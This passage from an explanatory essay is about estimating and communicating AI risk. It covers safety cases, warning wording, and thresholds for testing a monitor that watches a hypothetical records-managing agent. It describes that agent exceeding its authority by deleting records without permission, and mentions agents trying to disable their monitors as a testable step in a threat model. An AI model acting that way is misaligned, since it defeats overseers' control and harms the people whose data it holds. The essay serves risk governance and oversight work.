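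A new technology may need a larger allowance. According to the later reconstruction, a PRA done just before the Challenger launch would have understated the risk about fivefold. The same error here would mean a yearly chance of 39%. Incident records are a better guide than asking staff what might be missing, since even experienced mechanics failed to notice much of what researchers had removed from a fault tree.

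### What a safety case adds

A risk estimate that ranges from 0.4% to 93% isn't enough to decide what to do. A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer of the invented agent might claim that it is safe enough to manage customer records, then divide that claim into smaller ones about the agent, the monitor and the backups, with evidence for each. An estimate from a risk model can be part of that evidence.

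Suppose the company requires the developer to show that the yearly chance of serious harm is below 5%. The developer can't do so with the present range, so it has a good reason to pay for the test of the monitor. If critics instead had to show that the chance was above 5%, they couldn't do so with the same range either, and the developer would do better not to run the test.

Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. They say developers tend to build a system first and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers make aircraft safe through careful decisions throughout the design, not just through testing. A safety case that starts at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case when development begins and keep revising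 it until the system goes out of use.

It may also be impossible to make a convincing safety case for some systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* says developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases, but those for future systems will probably require major research breakthroughs. Developers don't fully understand how their models work, and people use these models for so many purposes that the harms the models might cause are hard to predict.

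Even a good safety case is of little use to a manager who doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that managers under time pressure will rely on partly AI-written documents that nobody has properly thought through. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and don't understand, and be tested on whether they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. For the invented agent, one test question might be what happens to the yearly chance if the monitor misses 10% of unauthorised actions instead of 5%. (It rises from about 10% to 18%.) Barrett and colleagues worked through their proposal for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

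OpenAI began using safety cases after the attack on Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before wider release.

A developer that writes its own case has an incentive to choose favourable methods. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall call this "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) and warn that companies could use it to avoid stricter regulation. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought developers should have to produce the basic risk model and outside evaluators should be able to challenge it with independent information. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. It will give METR and three other organisations access to some of its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens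 AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Writing the warning

An engineer who was worried about the invented agent might write:

> Experts believe there is a 10% chance that our AI agent will cause a catastrophe. We need to take this risk very seriously.

A manager can't tell from this what would count as a catastrophe, when it might happen, where the 10% came from or what to do. Even familiar probabilities can be unclear. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rained at some point on about 40% of similar days, though someone else might think it means rain over 40% of the region.

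A better warning would be:

> Our agent has roughly a 12% chance of causing serious harm next year, meaning a permanent loss of customer records or a cost of more than £1 million. The true chance could be below 1% or above 90%. We based the estimate on small tests of how often the agent exceeds its authority and how often the monitor misses this, and on our engineers' judgement of what share of missed actions would cause serious harm. The most likely cause is that the agent deletes records without permission and the monitor fails to flag it. We added a third to the expected number of incidents to allow for causes we haven't listed, but we did not include outsiders taking control of the agent. We ask that a person approve every deletion until we have tested the monitor with 1,000 planted actions. On 1 March we agreed to lift this restriction only if the monitor misses 16 or fewer. We would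 raise our estimate if it misses more than 50, or if the agent starts making payments.

Because the warning defines serious harm and covers one year, people can check later whether the event happened. Managers need to know the source of each number because they can ask for a better test of the monitor, but need a different expert to challenge the engineers' judgement. The mechanism explains why requiring approval for deletions should help. The engineers also make the estimate easier for colleagues to correct by stating what they left out and what would change their minds.

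The engineers chose 16 because a monitor that misses no more than 16 of 1,000 planted actions gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 2.5%, half the present estimate. If the other figures are right, the company could then expect at most 0.05 incidents a year from unnoticed actions and still 0.033 from unlisted causes, so the yearly chance of serious harm would be no more than about 8%. The test is demanding, since a monitor with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only about 22% of the time, while one with a miss rate of 1% would pass about 97% of the time. The company could plant more actions so that the test fails fewer monitors whose true miss rate is below 2.5%.

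The threshold applies to the actions the monitor misses rather than to the 12% yearly probability because anyone can count missed actions. If it applied to the probability, a manager could get below it by finding an expert with a lower estimate of the harm. Jackson and colleagues likewise expect thresholds agreed in advance to need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does.

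Someone warning about human extinction can't provide this much evidence. But they can still define the event and the period, say that the probability is a personal judgement, and name an earlier step in their threat model that a company could test for, such as agents trying to disable their monitors. They can then ask the company to agree what it will do if agents do try this in the test.

### Which advice has evidence behind it

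Researchers have tested a few of these suggestions separately. In the meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues, messages that combined statistics with stories persuaded people most, although a story is not a mechanism. People made fewer errors about overlapping groups when they estimated counts instead of percentages, which is a reason to write "16 of 1,000" instead of "1.6%". People gave a danger more weight when it had its own branch on a fault tree, so a separate line for unlisted causes may help.

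The rest of the advice is inferred from cases and from how engineers work. Thiokol's engineers had to propose and defend a temperature limit the night before the launch, which suggests that they would have been in a stronger position if NASA had already accepted one, though this can't be tested. No published experiment appears to have compared complete warnings like the two above, or to have shown that managers make better decisions when they receive the longer one.

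### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

Readers may mistake 12% for a measurement, as readers of the early shuttle studies could have mistaken NASA's 1 in 100,000 for one. The engineers could make this mistake less likely by writing "roughly 1 in 10", since their evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 10% from 12%. Leaving out the number would remove the false precision, but readers could then no longer compare the harm with the cost of preventing it.

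That comparison often doesn't require a precise number. Suppose serious harm would cost the company £5 million, and having people approve deletions would cost £100,000 a year and prevent 80% of the expected harm. The approvals are worth the money if the yearly chance of harm is above 2.5%, because 0.025 × 0.8 × £5 million is £100,000. A manager who puts the chance at 6% and an engineer who puts it at 30% should therefore both support the approvals. Someone who puts it at 1% would disagree, and the test of the monitor could help settle the argument.

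### Whether the mechanism crowds out other risks

Having people approve deletions would not make the agent safe, even if the approvals worked well. A manager who reads about deleted records may miss this. In the example, the listed path accounts for 0.1 expected incidents a year and the unlisted causes for 0.033. If approvals prevent 80% of the first group and none of the second, 0.02 and 0.033 expected incidents remain. The yearly chance of serious harm falls from about 12% to 5%, but most of the remaining risk comes from causes nobody has listed.

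After fixing the main problem, the company should therefore consider precautions that work whatever the cause, such as separate backups or a limit on how many records the agent can change in an hour. It should also repeat the calculation before the next warning, because the leading mechanism may have changed.

The choice of scenarios can cause the same problem before anyone writes a warning. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours attacks that were common in the past. It could easily miss their example of an AI agent using a new kind of malware to attack self-driving cars. They think such attacks are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but that assumption becomes less reliable over longer periods or if AI improves quickly.

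### Whether companies relax thresholds when they reach them

AI companies already set some thresholds in advance. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to release a model with "High" capability only after the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and to apply safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability. People can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently", and the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

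Some flexibility is sensible. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their safety policies as they learn more about the risks. If the company in the example found that its planted actions were unrealistic, it should change the test. But it should be suspicious of any change proposed only after a bad result.

Companies can also narrow a commitment when they carry it out. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November but argues that they fall short of that pledge. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, so it may extend access later.

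A default action can make a threshold harder to ignore. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a default that OpenAI adopted for likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue rather than on those who are worried. OpenAI could still change the rule, but it would have to do so deliberately.

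A company could make such changes harder by giving an outside evaluator a copy of the threshold before testing starts, publishing any later change with the reasons, and applying a looser threshold only to the next system. It also needs to decide how often it may repeat a test, because somebody will ask for another run if the monitor misses 17 planted actions when the limit is 16. A monitor that misses 2.5% of unauthorised actions has about a 4% chance of passing the 1,000-action test once, but about a one in six chance of passing at least once in five attempts.
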